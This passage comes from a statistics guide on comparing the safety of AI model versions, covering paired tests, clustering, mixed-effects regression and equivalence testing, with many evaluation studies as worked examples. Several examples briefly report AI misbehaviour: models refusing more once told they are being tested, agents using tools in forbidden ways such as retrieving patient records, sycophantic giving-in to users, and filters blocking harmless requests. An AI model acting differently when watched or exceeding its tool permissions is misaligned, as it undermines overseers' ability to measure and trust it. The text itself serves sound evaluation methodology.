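At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Answers were more consistent at temperature zero in Larsen's data, where a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across five runs. Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts. Some of the label differences came from the grader, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen's five answers were identical. An analyst can measure this grading noise by having the grader label the same answers twice.

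The texts probably differ because of how servers run models. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, which occasionally changes which token the model chooses and, with it, the rest of the answer.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave three small models the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring found a changed outcome in 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of capability comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 of the flagged cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were reworded refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

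A larger comparison of 15 models, this time without manual correction, found rates from 0% to 2.39%. It found no general tendency for safety outcomes to change more often than others. Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had changed before. With the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 changed again. None changed with a setting that makes the calculations independent of batch size, so developers can remove this source of variation, at least on that software and hardware.

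Batch effects are small enough to ignore in many comparisons. At a rate of 0.16%, we would expect fewer than one change in 400 prompts. Batch effects matter more when each model fails only once or twice, or when a model is unusually sensitive to them.

Perfect repeatability can be misleading. Kaya ran the models on one computer at temperature zero, and when the original Qwen and Llama answered 100 prompts again, every reply was identical, so the same-model baseline was zero. Yet 8-bit copies, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as the originals do, changed the label on 3.0% to 10.1% of forced-start prompts, with no significant net change for any model. Many replies were evidently so close to the border between complying and refusing that a tiny disturbance could change them. A slightly disturbed copy is therefore a better baseline here than an exact rerun.

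Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, and each answer is a single yes or no. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for single answers at the normal temperature, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

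Sampling at temperature zero may also change the failure rate. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 30% of the time in normal use can look safe at temperature zero, as it would under a majority vote. Temperature zero is useful for rechecking a fixed list of known failures, but a safety rate meant to describe ordinary use should be measured at the temperature users get.

### False replication

Suppose two models each answer ten prompts 240 times. The results file has 2,400 pairs, and statistical software will treat them as 2,400 independent observations unless the analyst specifies otherwise. With the corrected variances from Miller's example, that gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The formula for repeated answers gives

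√((1/12 + (1/3)/240) / 10) = 0.092

or 9.2 points, seven times as large. For a conclusion about prompts in general, these 2,400 pairs are worth about 49 prompts answered once each. Even a million answers per prompt would not raise that number above 50, because there would still be only ten prompts. (If the developer cares about those ten prompts alone, the standard error is 1.2 points and the repeated answers are useful.)

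The same problem arises with different prompts that are closely related, such as paraphrases, translations, or requests wrapped in the same jailbreak. A group of observations like this is a cluster. Miller's paired standard error for clustered data is

SE = √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (dᵢ − D) )² ) / n

where dᵢ is the difference between the models' outcomes on observation i, D is the net difference, and n is the number of observations. The inner sum covers the observations in one cluster, and the outer sum covers all clusters. When the differences within a cluster go in the same direction, they add up before the squaring and make the standard error larger. When they are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error.

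For example, suppose the 400 prompts in Table One are really 100 requests, each in four wordings. The 12 prompts on which only the old model failed are all the wordings of three requests, and the 2 on which only the new model failed are wordings of a fourth. Clustering by request raises the standard error from 0.93 to 1.79 percentage points, and the 95% interval then runs from −1.0 to 6.0 points. Even this interval is rough, because the models' results differ on only four requests. A permutation test that swaps the labels of whole requests gives a p-value of 0.25, compared with 0.013 when each prompt counts separately. If the 14 discordant pairs had come from 14 different requests, clustering would barely have changed the standard error.

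In Miller's data on single models, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. A paired comparison may need a smaller correction, because pairing already removes shared difficulty. However, the correction matters most when a safety update fixes every wording of a request at once, which could easily happen if the update targets that type of request.

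When clusters are equal in size, an analyst can get much the same result by averaging the differences within each cluster and treating each average as one observation, as Zhu and colleagues did with their biomedical scenarios. Mixed-effects models can also handle the dependence by giving each prompt its own baseline.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, checked how much repeated runs affected their results. They tested whether six models would use software tools in forbidden ways, such as retrieving patient records, under three system prompts, one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. They ran each configuration three times and compared every pair of system prompts within each model. Of these 18 comparisons, 16 were significant after a Bonferroni correction.

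Those tests treated repeated runs as independent, and Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that this makes the standard errors too small. They therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per configuration, which reduced each group from about 252 observations to 84. Of the 16 significant comparisons, 13 remained significant across 100 random selections, including all six between the neutral and the safety-focused system prompts.

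The 13 results are reassuring, but the other three are hard to interpret. They were the smallest effects among the 16, and discarding two thirds of the data also reduces power, so they may be real. The remaining 84 observations aren't fully independent either, because they come from 42 scenarios, each worded in two ways.

The tests were also unpaired, although every scenario appeared under all three system prompts. Ignoring the pairing probably made the standard errors too large, while ignoring the repetition made them too small, and it isn't clear which effect was larger. Averaging the answers for each scenario under each prompt and comparing those averages in pairs would have dealt with both problems without discarding any data.

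### Blocked and missing answers

Sometimes one model gives no answer because a content filter blocks the prompt or the server fails. The analyst can then drop the pair or assign the missing answer an outcome, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the new version in Table One has a content filter that blocked 10 of the 12 prompts on which only the old model failed. The discordant pairs still split 12 to 2 if blocked prompts count as safe, but they split 2 to 2, with no net difference, if the analyst drops them. Counting them as safe measures how the whole product behaves, including the improvement users get from the filter, while dropping them measures how the model behaves on prompts that get past the filter.

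Something similar happened in *Scam2Prompt*, which tests for malicious web addresses in generated code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 553 of the 1,377 prompts, and GPT-5's blocked 24. Counting only completed answers raised Gemini's rate of malicious code from 12.9% to 22.3% and GPT-5's from 22.0% to 24.7%. Among answers that the filters let through, the difference between the two models was no longer significant, and *Scam2Prompt* attributes Gemini's lower overall rate mainly to filtering.

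The rates per completed answer aren't a paired comparison, because Gemini completed 799 prompts and GPT-5 completed 1,227. A paired analysis needs prompts that both models completed. *Scam2Prompt* kept only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that all seven models had completed. With fewer than half of the prompts, the tests have less power, so some of the lost significance may reflect the smaller sample. The set also depends on every model in the study, so adding an eighth model with a strict filter could change the comparison between Gemini and GPT-5. For a comparison of two models, it is better to keep all the prompts that both completed.

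The remaining prompts are not a random sample of the original list either. Gemini's filter blocked 51% of the prompts that explicitly mentioned a scam site and 37% of the others. GPT-5 also failed more often on the prompts that mentioned a scam site (26%) than on the others (21%). Dropping the blocked prompts therefore removes a larger share of the prompts that were harder for GPT-5, which may make GPT-5 look better relative to Gemini.

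These data cannot show what Gemini would have written with the filter off. Its rate would have stayed at 12.9% if none of the 553 blocked answers had contained a malicious address, and would have been 53.1% if all of them had. An analyst can narrow this range only by making assumptions about the blocked prompts or by testing the model without its filter.

Counting a blocked prompt as safe also ignores that the user gets no answer. Gemini's filter blocked 40% of the developer-style requests in *Scam2Prompt*. A model that blocked everything would have a harmful-response rate of zero, so the comparison should include the share of blocked prompts and, ideally, an over-refusal rate on harmless prompts.

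Dropping pairs is less of a problem when the cause is unrelated to the content. Cartagena and Teixeira excluded 76 of 17,496 planned runs because of errors, too few to affect their main results. But technical failures can depend on content. A long harmful answer is more likely to hit a time limit than a one-line refusal, so excluding answers that timed out could make a model look safer than it is. It is best to rerun the missing prompts. If that isn't possible, the analyst can calculate the net difference twice, counting the missing answers first as safe and then as failures, to see whether the conclusion changes.

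## Mixed-effects models for paired safety data

McNemar's test compares two models on one answer per prompt. Many evaluations also have repeated answers, translations, several harm categories, more than one grader or a third version of the model. A mixed-effects model is a regression that can handle all of these in one analysis. It accounts for the pairing by giving each prompt its own randomly varying baseline, and it estimates the difference between models after adjusting for that baseline.

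### Building the regression

These regressions use odds, which are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. A 5% failure rate means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so an analyst can add up several effects without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1.

For an old and a new model, the simplest version is

log-odds of failure = α + β × new

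where "new" is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. α sets the overall level, and e^β is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change from the old model to the new. This version ignores the pairing. The mixed-effects version adds a baseline for each prompt:

log-odds of failure = α + β × new + uᵢ

uᵢ is high for prompts on which both models tend to fail. The regression assumes that these baselines follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates its standard deviation, σ_u. In common software the formula is `failure ~ model + (1 | prompt)`. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses this form, with a baseline for each medical case, because it collected 20 answers per case.

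The formula so far assumes that the update multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor on every prompt, but real updates are less even. *Beyond Simulations* tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on 30 questions about suicide. On the six riskiest, GPT-5 never answered directly, while GPT-5.1 did so 13.7% of the time. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers were to a single question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. A random prompt-by-model term, vᵢₘ, allows for this unevenness by giving each combination of prompt and model its own deviation. These deviations have standard deviation σ_v.

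An analyst needs repeated answers to the same prompt to estimate this term. With one yes/no answer per model and prompt, the data reduce to the four-cell table. Its four shares add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary, and α, β and σ_u already use all three. For example, one model might fail half the time on each of 20 prompts, while another always fails on 10 of them and never on the others. Both would produce about ten failures in a single run, so the analyst would need a second run to tell them apart.

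### From discordant pairs to an odds ratio

On prompt i, the old model's odds of failure are e^(α + uᵢ) and the new model's are e^(α + β + uᵢ). Dividing the probability that only the old model fails by the probability that only the new one fails gives e^(−β). The prompt's baseline cancels, so an analyst can estimate this ratio without knowing how hard any prompt is. The estimate is b/c, which for Table One is 12/2 = 6.

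This method, conditional logistic regression, uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed and estimates how likely each model was to be the one that failed. If β is zero, the two models are equally likely, which is the null hypothesis of McNemar's test. The chi-square version of McNemar's test is the score test, a standard significance test, for this regression. With one answer per model and positively correlated failures, the mixed-effects regression also gives b/c.

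The standard error of the logarithm of b/c is √(1/b + 1/c). For Table One, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 27. This interval is wide because the new model alone failed on only two prompts. For Table Two, the odds ratio is 19/9, or 2.1, with an interval from 0.96 to 4.7.

### Two odds ratios for one table

An analyst could also calculate an odds ratio from the overall failure rates. In Table One, the old model's odds are 20/380 and the new model's are 10/390, a ratio of 2.05. This is about a third of the ratio from the discordant pairs, but both are correct. An invented example with two equal-sized groups of prompts shows why.

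| | Old model fails | New model fails | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | 90% | 60% | 6 | 30 points |
| Easier prompts | 40% | 10% | 6 | 30 points |
| All prompts | 65% | 35% | 3.4 | 30 points |

The odds ratio is 6 on every prompt but 3.4 overall, even though neither model had easier prompts that would bias the comparison. The two figures differ because the overall odds ratio is calculated from probabilities averaged across prompts, and converting an average probability to odds does not give the average of the odds. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, because the overall difference equals the average of the differences on each prompt.

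The ratio of 6 compares the models on a given prompt, and 3.4 compares them across the population of prompts. The more the prompts differ in difficulty, the further apart the two ratios are. When failures are not too rare, a common approximation is

population log odds ratio ≈ β / √(1 + 0.35σ_u²)

Published values of σ_u² vary a lot. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares refusals of biological research questions, estimates it at 0.405. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that give in to pressure from users, reports 2.745. An odds ratio of 2 on a given prompt would correspond to about 1.9 across the population in the first case and 1.6 in the second. *RefusalBench* cites its small variance as a reason to use ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors, and *Talked Out of the Truth* cites its large one as a reason to use a mixed-effects model. It would be better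 to choose based on whether the study needs the odds ratio on a given prompt or the one across the population.

The population comparison is more suitable for a release decision. A developer needs to know how many harmful answers the new model will give across all the requests it receives, and the overall rates and their difference describe that directly. A ratio of 6 could mislead the developer, because the harmful-response rate in Table One only halves.

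The prompt-specific odds ratio suits claims about mechanism, such as the claim that a training method makes a model less likely to comply with a given request. It doesn't depend on the test set's mix of easy and hard prompts, provided the effect on the odds is similar across prompts.

### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate the population odds ratio directly. The analyst fits a logistic regression with no random baselines, groups the answers by prompt, and calculates the standard errors from how much the results vary between groups. For Table One, this gives an odds ratio of 2.05, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.5. The regression can include languages, categories and other factors, as a mixed-effects model can.

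Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used GEE alongside McNemar's test to examine whether four models refuse more often when told that they are in a safety test. Each model received 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, under each of five versions of an opening note. For the GEE, they grouped each model's answers by original prompt, across all languages and versions of the note, so its 5,970 answers to harmful prompts formed 199 groups.

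For Gemma-3-27B in English, telling the model about the test changed its response to 32 harmful prompts, all towards refusal. The prompt-specific odds ratio is therefore 32/0, which is infinite. But the refusal rate rose from 71.9% to 87.9%, so the population odds ratio is only about 2.9.

Their results also show that comparisons of effects depend on the scale used. For Sarvam-M, an Indian model, the note multiplied the odds of refusal by 2.35 on harmful prompts and 2.03 on harmless ones. Garg and colleagues therefore describe its response as generalised caution. In percentage points, though, refusals rose by about 10.5 on harmful prompts and 4.3 on harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmless prompts started below 5%, so this small rise was enough to roughly double the odds.

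### One formula for a realistic evaluation

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version on 400 harmful requests about fraud or hacking. Each request is in English and Hindi, each version answers five times, and two graders label every answer. A suitable formula is

`failure ~ version * category + language + grader + (1 | request) + (1 | request:version) + (1 | answer)`

The terms in brackets are random, and the asterisk lets the effect of the new version differ between categories. The reference case is the old version answering a fraud request in English, labelled by grader A. The table lists invented estimates on the log-odds scale, with their interpretations.

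| Term | Estimate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | −4.0 | The failure probability in the reference case is 1.8% on a typical request |
| New version | −0.7 | On the same fraud request, the new version has half the odds of failure |
| New version × hacking | +0.9 | On hacking requests the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, so the odds rise by 22% |
| Hindi | +0.5 | Both versions have 1.6 times the odds of failure in Hindi |
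| Grader B | +0.3 | Grader B's odds of recording a failure are about a third higher |
| Request (standard deviation) | 2.0 | A request one standard deviation harder than average has 7.4 times the odds |
| Request by version (standard deviation) | 0.8 | The effect of the update varies between requests |
| Answer (standard deviation) | 1.0 | Some answers are worse than others to the same request, so the two graders' labels tend to agree |

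The effect of the update on a single request varies with the difference between two request-by-version deviations, so its standard deviation is 0.8 × √2, or 1.13. With an average effect of −0.7, the new version would be worse on about 27% of fraud requests, even though it is safer on average. A third version would add its own row for each version effect, and the analyst could compare any two of the three from the same fit.

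To turn the estimates into percentage points, the analyst draws many requests from the fitted distribution, calculates each version's failure probability on each one, and averages the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this to report the effect of language model access on people's success at biology tasks.

The standard deviations in a mixed-effects model also show how much scores vary within and between questions. Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 22 language models. The average score was about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but on one set the language models were more consistent on each question and their scores varied more between questions. In a safety evaluation, separating these two kinds of variation would distinguish a few requests that nearly always cause failures from many that occasionally do. According to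 NIST's summary, mixed-effects models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions.

A grader-by-version term can reveal whether one grader favours a version and the other doesn't. Such biases are plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute notes that automatic graders tend to give higher marks to models from their own family. It proposes regressions that assess the models and the graders together.

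*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) shows how much graders can matter. The study gave 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. People rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a mixed-effects regression for ordered ratings included a baseline for each prompt and each rater. GPT-5's odds of a higher harm rating were about four times GPT-4o's on prompts with images (interval 2.6 to 6.6), but about half GPT-4o's on text-only prompts.

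The standard error for GPT-5 against GPT-4o was 0.24 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.06 for two models from the same round, probably because separate panels rated the two rounds, with 17 people in the first and 12 in the second. The variance between raters was 0.36, which for two separate panels gives a standard error of √(0.36/17 + 0.36/12), or 0.23, on its own. Having the same people rate both rounds would have reduced the standard error, while adding prompts would hardly have changed it.

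The 0.06 is probably too small, however, because each answer had at least 12 ratings and the regression had no term for the individual answer. It therefore treated ratings of the same answer as separate evidence about the model. Ford and colleagues also report that the software did not fully converge.

### Five chatbots and thirty questions about suicide

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixed-effects model to 30,000 answers. They put 30 questions to five language models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. Each language model answered each question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through its API, the interface that software developers use. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated the questions' risk on a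 five-level scale.

The outcome was whether the model answered directly, by giving specific information on what the question asked. A direct answer may be the right response to someone asking for help with suicidal thoughts, so it is not always a failure. An automatic grader labelled the answers and agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

The regression had fixed effects for model, access method and risk level, and a random intercept for each question. The last column of the table gives the odds ratios calculated from the overall rates.

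| Comparison | Odds ratio on a given question (95% interval) | Odds ratio from overall rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini against Claude | 0.47 (0.40 to 0.54) | 0.79 |
| Llama against Claude | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT against Claude | 0.11 (0.10 to 0.13) | 0.51 |
| Grok against Claude | 0.11 (0.09 to 0.13) | 0.51 |
| Website against API | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.10) | 0.48 |

ChatGPT answered directly 64.6% of the time and Claude 78.1%, a smaller difference than an odds ratio of 0.11 might suggest. On half of the questions, the two models gave the same number of direct answers, mostly because both always answered directly, so the whole difference came from the other half.

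The intervals for risk level are far wider. The odds ratio for low-risk against very-low-risk questions was 3.63, with an interval from 0.08 to 170. All five models answered the same questions, so the question baselines cancel when comparing models. Comparing risk levels means comparing five questions with four different ones, so the baselines don't cancel, however many times the models answered each question.

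A further regression let the effect of access (website or API) differ between models. The predicted rate of direct answers was lower on the website than through the API for Claude (67.8% against 83.0%), Grok (49.4% against 78.2%) and Llama (56.7% against 76.9%), and slightly lower for ChatGPT (62.4% against 66.0%). For Gemini, it was higher on the website (74.3% against 69.8%). A single odds ratio of 0.09 for access therefore doesn't show that the direction of the effect differed between models.

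Cantor and colleagues did not include a random question-by-model term, although 100 answers per combination would have let them estimate one. The term matters because the difference between the models varied by question. On the websites, Claude answered directly more often than ChatGPT on eight questions and less often on six. The average difference is 6.3 percentage points. Treating the 3,000 answers from each model as independent gives an interval from 3.9 to 8.7 points, but a paired analysis with one difference per question gives −3.6 to 16.1.

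The narrow interval is reasonable for these exact 30 questions, but the data do not show which website more often gives direct answers to other questions about suicide. The average also hides a reversal on the six riskiest questions. Claude's website gave no direct answers to these in 600 attempts, while ChatGPT's gave 35. Through the API, Claude gave 289 and ChatGPT gave 1.

### Separation, few clusters and the shape of the baselines

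If one model never fails, the best-fitting odds ratio is infinite, a problem called separation. For example, if there are six discordant pairs and all favour the new model, software usually stops at a very large estimate with an even larger standard error. The standard test on that estimate then gives a p-value near 1, although the exact McNemar p-value is 0.031.

A likelihood-ratio test avoids this by comparing how well the mixed-effects model fits the data with and without a term for the difference between the two AI models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* uses the test for this reason. However, the test's p-value can be too small when data are scarce. For the six pairs it is 0.004, about an eighth of the exact p-value.

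Separation can also remove the safest models from a study. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested whether 30 models took harmful actions when using software tools, and gave each model its own fixed baseline in a logistic regression. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never caused harm, so the regression could not use their data. Its main estimate, that a neutral prompt multiplies the odds of harm by 11.5 compared with an ethical one, therefore applies only to the 27 models that sometimes caused harm.

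The usual intervals for both GEE and mixed-effects models rely on having many clusters. *Lumen-bench* warns that its intervals are only approximate with 27 clusters. Having few models is a similar problem when language models are treated as a random effect. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, treats its five models as a random sample of language models, but five are too few to show reliably how much language models vary.

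The assumption that baselines are normally distributed may also fail, because many safety prompts almost never cause a failure and a few nearly always do. A non-normal distribution doesn't affect the odds ratio in the simplest paired design, where the baseline cancels, but it can distort predicted rates. This may partly explain why Cantor and colleagues' regression predicts 83.0% direct answers for Claude through the API, while the actual share was 87.5%.

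Conditional logistic regression needs no such assumption, but it drops every prompt on which the models always agree, so it cannot predict rates. Another option is to change the distribution. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) did this in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They found that models passed either all or none of their attempts at most tasks in GAIA, a test of AI agents, so they switched to a beta-binomial model, which can put most tasks' pass rates near 0% or 100%.

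### Partial pooling and priors

A Bayesian analysis handles scarce data by combining them with a prior, as in the interval Bowyer and colleagues propose. HiBayES fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions, in which each group's estimate also draws on data from related groups (partial pooling).

Suppose an update changes the log-odds of failure by −0.7 on average across harm categories, and the true effects vary between categories with a standard deviation of 0.5. One small category shows a change of −2.0 with a standard error of 1.0. The model gives that result a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 1.0²), or 0.2, and gives the average the remaining 0.8, so the pooled estimate for the category is −0.96. Its odds ratio moves from 0.14 to 0.38. The estimate for a category with thousands of answers on many different requests would hardly move. Pooling makes a developer less likely to announce a large change in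 a category with ten prompts, but it also pulls a real outlier towards the average.

A prior also keeps the estimate finite under separation. With six discordant pairs all in one direction, a normal prior on the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a most probable odds ratio of 3.6. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to 9.6. With so few pairs, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so an analyst should choose the prior before seeing the results and report how the estimate changes under another one.

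Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because they are explicit, so other researchers can criticise them. In their comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the prior for the spread between models has a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds, which implies that two models' overall odds typically differ by about 15%. Their datasets had hundreds or thousands of questions each, enough to outweigh this prior. In a safety test with a handful of failures, the same prior would pull the estimates for two quite different models close together.

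Some evidence suggests that the hierarchical approach is more stable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared it with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples clusters.

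However, a hierarchical model does not use pairing automatically. The HiBayES comparison of GPT-4o and Claude has terms for the model, the domain and the benchmark, but none for the individual question. It counts correct answers per benchmark and checks whether the two models' intervals overlap. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 reading questions, the intervals were 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%, so the difference was clear anyway. For a smaller difference, the analyst would need to add a baseline for each question and calculate an interval for the difference between the models.

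## Why a non-significant difference does not show equal safety

Developers often treat a non-significant result as evidence that an update did no harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as generally on par with its predecessors on harmful requests that include images, and notes that minor regressions on erotic content "had low statistical significance". OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's regression on hateful content was not statistically significant, but did not say how large a regression would have mattered.

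The argument behind such statements runs as follows:

1. A test found no significant increase in harmful answers.
2. If the new version were less safe, the test would have found a significant increase.
3. So the new version is no less safe.

Premise 2 is often false. Suppose an old and a new version of a model answer the same 400 harmful prompts. The old version fails on 10 and the new one on 11. They share 6 failures, so the new version alone fails on 5 prompts and the old version alone on 4. The exact McNemar p-value is 1, the highest possible.

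The net rise in failures is 0.25 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 0.75 points. The 90% interval runs from a fall of about 1.0 point to a rise of about 1.5 points, so the harmful-response rate may have fallen from 2.5% to 1.5% or risen to 4.0%. If the true rise were one point, a test with this many prompts and this discordance rate would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

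A non-significant difference is even weaker evidence of equal safety when a category has few prompts. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking and said that most regressions were not significant. GPT-5.5 scored 92.5% for safety on extremism, while the earlier models in the comparison all scored 100%. If that category had 40 prompts, three new failures would explain the drop, and the exact p-value would be 0.25.

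### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is too large to accept, and the data have to rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 2 points, it works like this for the example:

1. Choose the margin before seeing the results.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the new version fails at least 2 points more often. The estimate of +0.25 is 1.75 points below the margin, or 2.33 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.010.
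3. Test the null hypothesis that the new version fails at least 2 points less often. The estimate is 2.25 points above −2, or 3.0 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.001.
4. Declare the versions equivalent within 2 points only if both p-values are below 0.05, as they are here.

An analyst can get the same answer by checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside the interval on each side. The two tests need no Bonferroni correction, because both must reject their null hypotheses to show equivalence. If the true difference is outside the margin, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

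With a margin of 1 point, the test for an increase gives a p-value of 0.16, so the example fails the equivalence test. It could not have passed with nine discordant pairs, because the interval is about 2.5 points wide, wider than the 2-point range from −1 to +1. The normal approximation is rough with so few discordant pairs, but Tango's interval, −1.1 to +1.7, leads to the same conclusion at both margins.

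A non-inferiority test uses only the test for an increase in the harmful-response rate, so it suits most safety updates, where a decrease is welcome. An equivalence test is better for claiming that a change, such as compressing a model, leaves its behaviour as it was. The example passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 percentage points but fails it with a margin of 1 point.

To plan such a test, an analyst can adapt the earlier formula for the number of prompts:

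n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Here d is the discordance rate and m is the margin. At the example's discordance rate of 2.25%, a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin needs about 1,390 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are truly equal. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the test needs about 1,930 prompts. If the new version is truly 0.25 points worse, even the non-inferiority test needs about 2,470.

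A difference can also be statistically significant and within the margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside "scaffolds", programs that call a model several times to complete a task. One scaffold, which lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points. The fall was significant (p = 0.017) but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered before collecting the data. Gringras says the margin is meant to separate "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm".

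### What happens when the result decides a release

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two release rules. A "no detected harm" rule releases an update unless its measured loss is significantly greater than the tolerance. A non-inferiority rule releases it only if the data rule out a loss as large as the tolerance. Suppose an update lowers a quality score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The "no detected harm" rule releases the update about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

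Noisier data make the "no detected harm" rule easier to pass, which gives a developer who relies on it a reason to test less. Correcting for many comparisons also makes the rule easier to pass. In one simulation with 512 test examples per category, an update had a true loss of 2.2 points in one category, slightly over the tolerance of 2.0. The update passed the "no detected harm" rule 92.7% of the time when that was the only category, and 99.7% of the time with 32 categories, because the Bonferroni correction made harm harder to detect in each test. It passed the exact non-inferiority rule less than 3% of the time in both cases. This update was borderline, but the 20-point example shows that the problem isn't limited to such cases.

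A non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of categories if the update has to pass in all of them. But with more categories, a safe update is more likely to fail in one by chance. The rule can also reject good updates when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test images per digit. No update passed, although some had slightly raised average accuracy.

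Setting a margin without testing against it gives much less protection. *ReSI* (2026), a method for repeated rounds of safety training, requires that full compliance with 50 harmless prompts fall by no more than 3 percentage points. Each prompt is worth 2 points, so a new version passes if it fully complies with one fewer prompt but fails if it complies with two fewer, and chance can easily decide which happens. In the simulation with the slightly harmful update, a rule that only compared the estimate with the tolerance released the update about 41% of the time.

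### The case for testing for degradation

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon on making models cheaper to run, argue instead that the useful check is a one-sided test for degradation. A developer who makes many small technical changes needs a test that detects real damage and ignores noise. A fixed threshold is poor at separating the two. Earlier researchers had treated accuracy losses of up to 2 points as negligible, but with enough questions a much smaller loss is clearly real.

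Their test is the one-sided exact McNemar test. When the new model did worse, the p-value is about half the two-sided value, which makes the test more sensitive. In the 5-to-4 example, the p-value is 0.5.

One method for combining several benchmarks calculates three p-values. The first comes from adding up the discordant pairs across all the benchmarks, the second from the largest standardised drop on any benchmark, and the third from Fisher's method, which merges the benchmarks' separate p-values. The method raises an alarm if any of the three is below 0.05. Its false-positive rate could in theory reach 15%, but was usually lower in simulations.

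Tests of the method used several models and up to 25,282 questions. Four changes that should have made no difference, such as running the same model on other hardware, altered the outcome on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, and the method flagged none of them. It did flag a 39-point drop that pointed to a software bug. The table shows four of the other results. Its last column adds 1.645 times the published standard error to each drop, which gives the upper end of the 90% interval.

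| Model and change | Drop in accuracy (points) | One-sided p-value, all questions pooled | Upper end of 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit numbers | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit numbers | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 1.10 |

With this much data, the two approaches work well together. The 8B model with 8-bit numbers shows no significant loss, and the interval also rules out any loss above about a third of a point. The 70B model with 8-bit attention is significantly worse but would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin. (Kübler and colleagues say that drops of 0.3% can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation. This is too strong for the 70B result, because a Bonferroni correction for their three p-values raises 0.025 to 0.075.)

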